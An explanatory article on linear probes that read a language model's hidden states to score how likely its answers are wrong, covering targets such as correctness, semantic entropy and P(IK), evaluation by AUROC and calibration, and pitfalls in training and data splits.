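# Interpretability probes as audit tools for detecting model uncertainty

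## What an uncertainty probe is and what an overseer wants from it

An uncertainty probe is a small classifier that takes as input some of the numbers a large language model computes internally while answering a question. It turns them into a single score that estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong, or to change if someone asked again. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The score is for an overseer, the person or system that decides which answers to pass on, block or check.

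Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, one in ten of them wrong, and reviewers can check only some of them. If they choose answers at random, about nine in ten of those they read will be correct. The overseer wants a score that ranks wrong answers near the top, so that reviewers spend less time on correct ones. Researchers have shown many times that a model's internal numbers carry some information about its errors. Whether that information is good enough for choosing which answers to review is a harder question.

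### From text to hidden states to a score

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. At each token's position, a layer combines the current vector with information from earlier tokens and passes the result to the next layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

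Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, has 28 blocks, each producing a hidden state of 3,584 numbers (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*). This makes about 100,000 numbers for every token the model reads or writes, and a user sees none of them. These numbers result from training, and nobody assigned them meanings. A probe tests whether some weighted combination of them tracks a property the overseer cares about.

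The usual probe is linear. It takes one hidden state h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each entry of h by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The total can be any number, and the sigmoid maps it to the range from 0 to 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. The probe for the Qwen model has 3,585 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly seven billion in the model.

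A developer sets those numbers by collecting questions, letting the model answer them and marking each answer right or wrong. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until wrong answers tend to get a high p and right answers a low one. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and the probe measures how far along that direction each hidden state lies.

### Ranking, calibration and false alarms

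The most common measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC of 0.80 means that the probe ranks about 80 out of 100 such pairs correctly. Many papers score answers for correctness instead of error, which reverses the scale but doesn't change the AUROC.

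*HARISSA* (2026) reports this measure for probes on small models that run on local devices. On medical exam questions, a probe that read the hidden state before the model began to answer scored 0.63, and one that read it after the answer scored 0.83. The later state reflects the question and also what the model wrote, while the earlier state reflects only the question. Part of the gap probably comes from the developers' fine-tuning, which targeted the later reading.

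AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores. If a developer halves every score, the AUROC doesn't change, even though an answer that scored 0.8 now scores 0.4. An overseer who wants to read the score as a probability needs calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of answers that score 0.3 should be wrong. A standard summary is expected calibration error, the average gap between the mean score and the observed frequency when answers are binned by score, so zero is ideal.

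To act on the score, an overseer sets a threshold and flags every answer that scores above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that are flagged. Two probes with the same AUROC can catch quite different numbers of errors at a low false-alarm rate, because AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no overseer would choose.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A model can be uncertain because it lacks a fact or because the question is ambiguous. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that asks for the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel. There is one right answer, but a model that has not retained the page can only spread its probability over plausible words. A model also spreads its probability when asked "When did the war end?" without context, because each war gives a different right answer.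 Even if it had memorised every date, it would still have to guess which war the user meant.

Missing knowledge and an ambiguous question can look alike in the output. If the model lacks knowledge, the overseer needs a source or a reviewer who can look up the fact, whereas an ambiguous question should go back to the user. A probe that learns only from right-or-wrong labels isn't trained to distinguish the two, and if the answer key lists only one of several valid dates, some correct answers will be labeled wrong. ffrench-Constant and colleagues point to earlier work in which uncertainty estimates got worse on questions with more than one valid answer.

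### Why look inside the model

An alternative to using a probe is to ask the model how sure it is. The number or phrase it gives is its stated confidence. This method needs no access to the model's internals, and sometimes it works very well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) put 100 trivia questions to each of two models and obtained AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 from stated confidence alone, which is better than many probes achieve. These figures are rough, because each model made only eight or nine errors. Stated confidence also changed with the wording of the request. When the researchers kept the answers fixed and rephrased the question about confidence, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

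Stated confidence has done much worse elsewhere. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and scored them by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser would.

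Language also makes a difference. Across seven models, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence in African languages, against 0.429 for confidence computed from token probabilities; in English the two were about equal. The most awkward result for an overseer is in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tests how six frontier models judge an author's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. With three of the models, an overseer who sent the low-confidence answers to review would have reviewed the answers that were more likely to be right. This is one narrow task, but the overseer could not have detected the problem from the stated confidence alone.

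Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of the sampled answers spread. Sampling takes a lot of compute, because three extra samples per question would turn the assistant's 10,000 answers a day into 40,000. It also misses any error that the model repeats. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, one model made nine errors, and for four of them all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer.

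A probe avoids most of this extra computation because the model already computes its hidden states to write the answer. The probe adds a few thousand multiplications to the billions the model performs anyway. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran probes in the same pass that produced the text, so a doubtful name or date got its score as it appeared. Using a probe requires access to the hidden states. A developer can read those of its own model, and anyone can read those of an open-weight model, but a customer who reaches a closed model through a paid interface usually cannot.

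An overseer can also use output confidence, a measure of certainty computed from the probabilities the model gives its output tokens. It takes about as few resources as a probe, and anyone who can read hidden states can nearly always read these probabilities too. But it misses confident errors, which are wrong answers with high output confidence. There would be little point in building probes if they mostly duplicated output confidence.

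### Early probes

The first probes in this line of work were designed to detect truth in general rather than to help reviewers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model represents as true without giving the probe any correct answers. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's hidden states for both versions. They then searched for a direction in those states that gave the two versions probabilities close to zero or one that also added up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should.

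Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method, which uses no labels, answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Reading the answer from the model's own output, corrected for bias towards one option, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. When one model's prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions meant to mislead it, the accuracy of its output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy held steady.

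In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used 6,084 short statements labeled true or false, on six topics such as cities, companies and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network, slightly larger than the linear probe above, on hidden states from five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. When they gave one of those language models a few worked examples and asked it to judge the statements, its accuracy was about 54%, barely above chance.

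Most of those statements came from tables and textbook-style facts. An uncertainty probe has the narrower job of judging an answer the model has just produced. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of internal signal for that job in *From Signals to Transfer*. They found plain linear probes on raw hidden states hard to beat when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but the probes lost much of their advantage on other kinds of task.

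### Recoverable, additional, usable

Results like these can support three different claims about a probe, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the information is recoverable, meaning that a probe can read it from hidden states better than chance on held-out data. Even this may fail because, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains, correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and nothing forces a model to represent it. By contrast, a model does compute its decision to refuse, so its hidden states must carry some trace of that decision. Still, every probe described so far beat chance, and recoverability is no longer the interesting dispute for most models and question types.

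A stronger claim is that the probe adds information to what the output already shows. Li and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model had to name entries in two cybersecurity catalogues from their descriptions. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist. A probe on the Qwen model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.944, while a classifier that used only the prompt, the answer text, the token probabilities and repeated samples reached 0.989. Combining the two raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.0016. On multiple-choice questions, the same model's hidden states added 0.029, so the benefit depends on the task. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied probes for a different target, how badly a model predicts each next token. Across 14 models, output confidence accounted for about 60% of the probe's apparent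 signal on average.

The overseer needs the probe to be usable, meaning that its alarms catch enough errors at a false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle, on the questions the assistant will receive. A probe can easily pass the test of recoverability and still not be usable. Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught about 65% of the invented items, and a variant that also adjusted the model's weights caught 72%.

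Obeso and colleagues judged even the better variant too unreliable for production. When they had the system stop and decline to answer whenever the score passed a threshold, meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones. If the linear probe's rates carried over to the assistant with 10,000 answers a day, reviewers would get 900 false alarms daily, and about a third of the errors would go unflagged. A team with time to check 300 answers could not use an alarm at that setting, no matter how clearly the hidden states separate right from wrong answers on average.

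## Choosing what the probe should predict

A developer can train the same kind of linear probe on almost any label, and papers about uncertainty use at least four: whether one particular answer is correct, how often the model would answer the question correctly, how widely its answers differ in meaning, and how likely it is to reach a correct result from a half-finished piece of reasoning. Probes for all four produce a number between 0 and 1, but the same answer can be alarming by one measure and unremarkable by another, so what an alarm means depends on the label.

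### Whether this answer is correct

Most of the probes described so far predict correctness, so the developer has to check the model's answers against a key. A string match may be enough for short answers, but another language model usually has to grade longer ones. The two methods don't always agree, and their mistakes carry over into the probe. Labels can also apply to parts of an answer, such as the individual names, dates and citations that Obeso and colleagues labeled.

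An alarm from a probe trained to predict whether answers are correct means that answers with similar hidden states were often wrong in the training data. That is close to what the overseer of an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day wants to know. The drawback is that training requires an answer key for a large set of questions, and any error in the key becomes an error in the probe's target.

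### Whether the model can answer the question at all

Sometimes an overseer wants a warning before the model writes anything, for example to send the question to a stronger model. No answer exists yet, so the target has to be a property of the model and the question together. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called this target P(IK), the probability that "I know", and measured it as the share of sampled answers that are correct. They drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, at which the model samples each token in proportion to its probability. If 20 of the 30 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" in the training set. A classifier trained on those copies does best by outputting 20/30, or about 0.67.

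Their classifier was not strictly a probe, because they fine-tuned the whole language model along with it. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged, sampled 32 answers per question, and trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state to predict the share of those answers that were correct.

Kadavath and colleagues' largest classifier, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia at separating questions the model usually gets right from the rest. Its score, P(IK), also responded to context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, adding a Wikipedia article with the answer before the question raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%. Transfer to other tasks was uneven. When trained on trivia alone, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages.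 Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data raised the LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853.

An overseer cannot use P(IK) to identify which of a model's answers to a question are wrong, because all of them get the same score. If a model had a 60% success rate on every question, a perfect P(IK) probe would give every answer 0.6, and its AUROC for detecting wrong answers would be 0.5. The probe can detect errors only to the extent that some questions are harder for the model than others.

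A high success rate doesn't always reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the integers in that range are composite, so a model that picks one at random has a P(IK) of about 0.75.

The score may also depend largely on how hard a question is for any model, rather than on whether the particular model can answer it. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only the second model answered correctly. The second model showed a similarly small gap, scoring about 0.07 higher on the questions that only it answered correctly.

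*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes predicted how hard people find a question better than they predicted the model's own success rate. The probes read hidden states before the model answered, and their rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but 0.40 to 0.64 for success rate. In GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model, the probes predicted success rate less accurately as the researchers raised the reasoning effort. One plausible reason is that with longer reasoning, more of the outcome depends on what happens after the probe takes its reading.

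### How much the answers vary in meaning

Correctness and P(IK) both require an answer key. Semantic entropy needs only the model's own answers, and a developer computes it in three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a smaller language model trained for the purpose can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one cluster. "France" would get its own, because being in Paris entails being in France but not the reverse.
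3. Compute the entropy of the clusters, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k.

Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of six, three and one. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten mean the same, the only share is 1, and because ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0.

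Semantic entropy does not depend on which answer is correct. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong, and ten answers split into clusters of 6, 3 and 1 give 0.90 whichever cluster is correct. A low score therefore means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same limitation, and a more accurate probe will give scores closer to zero on errors that the model repeats.

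Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. Across nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Semantic entropy misses self-consistent errors, so it misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

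Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 when every error in the test set was self-consistent, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 when every error was inconsistent. The low figures nearly follow from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. Their results for correctness probes are more informative. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones. Hidden states therefore carry some information about repeated errors that sampling does not reveal.

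The same weakness shows up on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on this dataset and 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes.

In a long answer, a false claim becomes part of the text the model continues from, and further false claims may follow with little variation. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy in four Qwen models was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later false claims as first ones.

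### Training a probe to predict semantic entropy

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that needs repeated sampling only during training. For each training question, they had the model answer once and stored a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the semantic entropy and labeled it high or low, choosing the cut-off that kept the values within each group closest together. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state. The method didn't require marking answers as right or wrong, so they could use any collection of suitable questions.

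Kossen and colleagues tested probes on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and on the last token of the answer. At the end of the answer, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did slightly worse at the end of the question. Some of the highest figures came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-no questions. Because these have few possible answers, they tend to have low entropy, so a probe can do well on that dataset by recognising the type of question.

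A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model, a passage containing the answer along with each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it was trained without such passages.

An overseer cares more about wrong answers than about entropy, so Kossen and colleagues also compared their semantic entropy probes with probes trained on correctness. When the test questions came from the training datasets, the two kinds differed by less than three AUROC points on average for each model. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes were better by 2 to 10 points. Sampling ten answers and computing the semantic entropy directly detected errors better than either kind of probe.

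Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why semantic entropy probes transfer better than correctness probes. First, semantic entropy is a property of the model, so hidden states may encode it more directly than they encode a fact about the world. In support of this, their probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness probes predicted correctness. Second, a correctness probe may learn which topics in its training set the model is good at, which helps little on a different dataset.

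A later comparison by Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, was less favourable. They trained both kinds of linear probe on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Both probes read the last token before the answer, so they differed mainly in their labels. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

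| Dataset | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy from ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA (medical exams) | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 |

The correctness probe clearly did better on two datasets and equally well on the third. Phillips and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so their results don't contradict the transfer advantage that Kossen and colleagues reported. The results suggest that a developer who has labeled questions like those the model will receive should train the probe on those labels.

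The better signal also depended on the model. On trivia, sampled semantic entropy scored higher than the correctness probe for Llama (0.884 to 0.813) but lower for Qwen (0.844 to 0.888). Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, but the correctness probe still gave them different scores. Since the two signals were only moderately correlated, Phillips and colleagues combined them. On trivia, the entropy and correctness probes together averaged about 0.82 across the four models, roughly the same as sampling, without the need to generate extra answers. On the two medical datasets, the combination improved on the better of the two probes by at most about 0.01.

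A third property, familiarity, can be mistaken for uncertainty. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested how well different signals separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A measure of how widely activations spread in a single pass scored 0.94 to 0.98, while semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.83. But semantic entropy scored 0.78 to 0.87 at detecting factual errors in answers about 126 athletes, and the activation measure failed. A model can recognise a name and still invent details about the person, so a developer who tested only on obscure names could mistake a familiarity detector for an error detector.

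### Whether a line of reasoning can still succeed

Reasoning models write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. An overseer might want to stop a hopeless attempt early, or have the model go back to the point where it went wrong. Labelling every step by whether the final answer is correct is a poor guide to either decision. Suppose a model sets up a problem correctly, makes a sign error halfway through and carries the error to the end. The final answer is wrong, so every step is labelled "wrong", including the sound ones.

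In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) instead use the continuation value, the probability that the model reaches a correct answer if it continues from a given point in the trace. To estimate it, they cut the trace at that point, let the model continue several times and count how many of these continuations, called rollouts, end correctly. In the example, the value would be high before the sign error and close to zero after it.

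The labels take a lot of compute to produce and are imprecise. Subhnil and colleagues ran 8 rollouts at every second step of most traces, and up to 16 at some. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from 8 rollouts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

In theory, final-answer labels could serve the same purpose with less compute. Over many traces, correct answers follow good partial solutions more often than bad ones, so a probe trained on final answers should learn the continuation value at each step. Subhnil and colleagues point out that this holds only if the hidden states retain everything in the partial trace that is relevant to the outcome. They also trained two probes on the same layers, one with final-answer labels and one with rollout rates from failed traces. The two probes ranked different kinds of failed trace in opposite orders, but they also differed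 in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the disagreement.

A probe that predicts the outcome early in a trace may be detecting how easy the question is rather than following the reasoning. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Four tokens leave almost no room for a mistake, so the probe was probably relying in part on the question's difficulty, which makes its target close to P(IK). In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe predicted whether the model's next intermediate answer would be correct, and its predictions improved as the model got closer to writing that answer. Those results fit better with a probe that follows the reasoning itself.

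### When the model makes too few mistakes

A probe trained to predict correctness, P(IK) or continuation value needs examples of the model failing. If the model answers 98% of the available questions correctly, there are only 20 errors per 1,000 questions to train a probe with several thousand weights. If it answers all of them correctly, a probe can fit the data perfectly by always predicting success.

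Harder questions are expensive to write and don't stay hard for long. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at around $120,000 for 398 questions. It also notes that leading models' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

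Hager and colleagues proposed impairing a copy of the model until it becomes unsure about easy questions, whose answers are known. They train a probe on the copy's hidden states and errors, then use it on the original model. Users still get answers from the original, so accuracy doesn't suffer.

The copy was impaired by either dropout or unlearning. Dropout zeroes a random share of the values in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Unlearning adjusts the model's weights to make the known answers to a set of science questions less likely. The probes were trained on 1,000 easy questions, which the unimpaired models answered with over 90% accuracy.

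The weak point is that the probe is trained on one model's hidden states and then applied to another's. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine similarity between the two sets of hidden states, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.68 at a dropout rate of 16% and 0.49 at 24%. Too little dropout leaves the probe too little uncertainty to learn from, but too much makes the hidden states it trains on too different from those it will be used on. Hager and colleagues assumed they had no hard questions with known answers for tuning the dropout rate, so they chose the rate at which the probe's predictions on easy questions varied most.

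They tested the probes in 12 settings, combining two sets of difficult questions (GPQA and MMLU-Pro), three models, and readings taken before or after the answer. Their main measure was the Brier score, the same average squared gap that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used to score stated confidence, so lower is better. The dropout probe beat a probe trained on the unimpaired model in 11 settings, and the unlearning probe did so in 10.

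Most of the gain was in calibration. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, with the reading taken after the answer, dropout cut the Brier score from 0.494 to 0.227 and the calibration error from 0.551 to 0.179. But the AUROC also fell, from 0.685 to 0.624. Across the 12 settings, dropout lowered the AUROC in six, and unlearning raised it in only four. An overseer who uses the score to rank answers for review would gain little from either method.

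Even the improved Brier scores are modest. Llama's accuracy on GPQA was 24.7%, and giving every answer a 24.7% chance of being right would have scored 0.186, better than the probe's 0.227. Dropout beats this kind of constant forecast in just two of the 12 settings. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could make that forecast without hard questions to measure accuracy on, but it shows that we can learn little about individual answers from these scores. Dropout could also make the probe too pessimistic on easy questions. For Phi-4, with the probe's reading taken before the answer, it worsened the Brier score on an easy science test from 0.026 to 0.119.

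Ambiguous questions are easy to write and no model can answer them reliably, but a probe trained to detect them can fail to predict errors. Hager and colleagues trained probes to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones and used them to predict errors. For Llama on GPQA, with hidden states read after the answer, the AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.435, which is worse than guessing. Ambiguity and missing knowledge evidently look too different in the hidden states for one to stand in for the other.

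Semantic entropy also gets around the shortage, because a developer can train on hard questions even if nobody knows the answers. Hager and colleagues did not compare their method with semantic entropy.

### Matching the target to the audit question

| What the overseer wants to know | Target | What training requires | What a reassuring score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer wrong? | Correctness | An answer key | Errors unlike those in the training data |
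| Should the model attempt this question? | P(IK) | An answer key and about 30 samples per question | Whether the answer it then gives is one of its bad ones |
| Would the model say something else next time? | Semantic entropy | About ten samples per question and no answer key | Errors that the model repeats |
| Is this attempt worth continuing? | Continuation value | An answer key and rollouts from many points in each trace | Whether every step so far is sound |

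For the assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day, correctness is the natural first choice if the developer can label enough questions like those users ask. An entropy probe is worth adding if it improves the ranking on those questions. If there is no answer key, the entropy probe may be the only option. The overseer should then check some of the low-scoring answers against outside sources, because the repeated errors will be among them.

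## Training the probe

A developer needs three separate sets of questions to build a correctness probe for an assistant. The developer fits the probe's weights on the training set, uses the validation set to make choices such as which layer to read, and leaves the test set alone until every choice is final.

### From questions to a fitted probe

The developer starts by having the model answer the questions. Using ready-made right and wrong answers from a benchmark would be less work, but the probe may then fail on text the model writes itself. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a small test of this on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions about common misconceptions. A probe separated ready-made right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.943. But on answers the model had generated, the direction between the averages of those two groups scored 0.477, slightly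 worse than guessing.

Sampling several answers to each question gives the probe right and wrong answers to many of the same questions. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, sampled 32 answers to each trivia question and labeled them by approximate string matching against an answer key. This matching marks a request for clarification as a wrong answer, and models asked for clarification much more often on a test set about obscure people and things. A developer should read some of the answers labeled wrong before training on them.

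Next, the developer runs the model over each question and answer and saves the hidden states. At two bytes per number, the hidden states from all 28 layers of the Qwen model take up about 200 kilobytes per token, so saving one token from each of 10,000 answers takes about 2 gigabytes. The text has to be formatted exactly as it will be when the probe is in use. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that inserted the start-of-text marker twice. With this bug, a probe on Mistral-7B scored 0.534, close to chance. Fixing the bug changed both the score and the layer that looked best.

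The probe can take its reading before the model answers or at the end of the answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses the answer's second-last token. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), moving a linear probe from the prompt to the answer raised its AUROC on English questions from 0.755 to 0.894 for Mistral and from 0.769 to 0.811 for Llama-3.1.

To choose a layer, the developer trains a probe on each one and compares the probes on the validation questions. Comparing them on the test questions would favour a layer that scored well there by chance, and would inflate its reported score. Lee and colleagues estimated this bias at no more than 0.010 with their datasets of 4,000 to 20,000 examples, but it can be larger with smaller datasets. Across three models, their probes averaged 0.918 on the last layer, 0.941 on the middle layer and 0.952 on the best one,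 which was layer 14, 16 or 18 depending on the model. Averaging the probes from the five best layers gave 0.954, so a developer doesn't need to find the single best layer.

Fitting then means minimising a loss, usually cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights:

L = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, p is the probe's output, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty matters because several thousand weights can easily fit accidental patterns in a few thousand answers. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, adding a strong penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952. The validation set determines λ.

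A fitted probe may still be overconfident or underconfident. A common correction replaces sigmoid(z) with sigmoid(az + c), where z = w·h + b is the probe's score before the sigmoid. The developer chooses a and c so that the probe's probabilities match the error frequencies on questions not used to fit w. As long as a is positive, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. The developer runs the probe on the test set only after making this correction.

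### Why the split must follow the question

Suppose the model gives ten answers to a hard question and nine are wrong. If the developer randomly splits the answers to all questions into training and test sets, both sets will probably include some of these ten. The hidden states contain information about the question, so the probe can learn that answers to this question are usually wrong and score well on the test without detecting anything about the individual answers. Learning this won't help the probe when a user asks a new question.

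Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers per question and compared splitting the data by question with splitting it by answer. They report that having the same questions in the training and test sets can inflate a detector's measured performance. They also note that the released code of an earlier detector splits by answer, so some published scores probably contain this error.

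Even with a split by question, a probe can score well by recognising hard questions in general. Sharma and colleagues therefore also report a within-question AUROC, which compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. A probe that gives every answer to a question the same score, as a P(IK) probe does, gets 0.5 on this measure.

Information can also leak between the training and test sets when different questions share a subject or source. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors on questions about scientists. When questions about the same person could appear in both sets, the AUROC of a small neural network rose from 0.730 to 0.904. Another method gained only about 0.01 on Llama, so this kind of leak can change which detector looks best. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a smaller effect, up to 0.03, for financial questions that shared source documents. In *The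 Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003. A developer can't tell in advance how large the effect will be, and grouping related questions takes almost no extra work.

Leakage between the training and test sets can even push a probe's accuracy below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. After a random split, the other example in a test example's pair was often in the training set, and the probe copied its label. The probe's accuracy at one layer was 0.244, compared with 0.56 when both examples in each pair were kept in the same set.

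The same grouping by question applies when calibrating the probe, choosing an alarm threshold and computing error bars. Answers to the same question are not independent, so *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

### A worked case: invented names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues, whose probe flags invented details in long answers, followed most of these steps on a large scale. They started with 2,280 existing prompts that ask for facts and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, citations and accounts of court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages a model to invent some.

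To label the answers, the researchers gave each one to Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Claude picked out entities, such as names, dates and references, and marked each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as invented. They discarded any marked passage that did not appear word for word in the answer, because Claude sometimes invented passages too.

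Two audits tested the labels. In the first, a person checked 50 entities by web search and agreed with the label for 84% of them. The second used 100 passages based on Wikipedia, with 904 planted errors. The annotation caught 729 of the errors, or 80.6%. Of the unchanged entities it labeled, it wrongly flagged 15.8% as errors.

The researchers trained the probes for Llama-3.3-70B on about 25,000 labeled answers from the five models they studied. Llama-3.3-70B supplied 8,000 long answers and 1,000 short trivia answers. They set aside 2,000 other prompts for testing long answers. Many of the new prompts came in groups of 20 on the same topic, and the researchers don't mention keeping each group entirely within the training or test set. Any leak between the two sets was probably small, because the probe did just as well on medical prompts from a separate dataset.

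The probe reads a hidden state 95% of the way through the model and gives every token a score. The simplest loss would compare each token's score with the label of its entity. But in "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, and this loss would also penalise the probe for a low score on "born". The researchers therefore combined two terms:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i in s).

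Here BCE(y, p) = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p) is the cross-entropy for one prediction. The first sum runs over tokens, where wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest. The second runs over entities s and uses only the highest token score in each.

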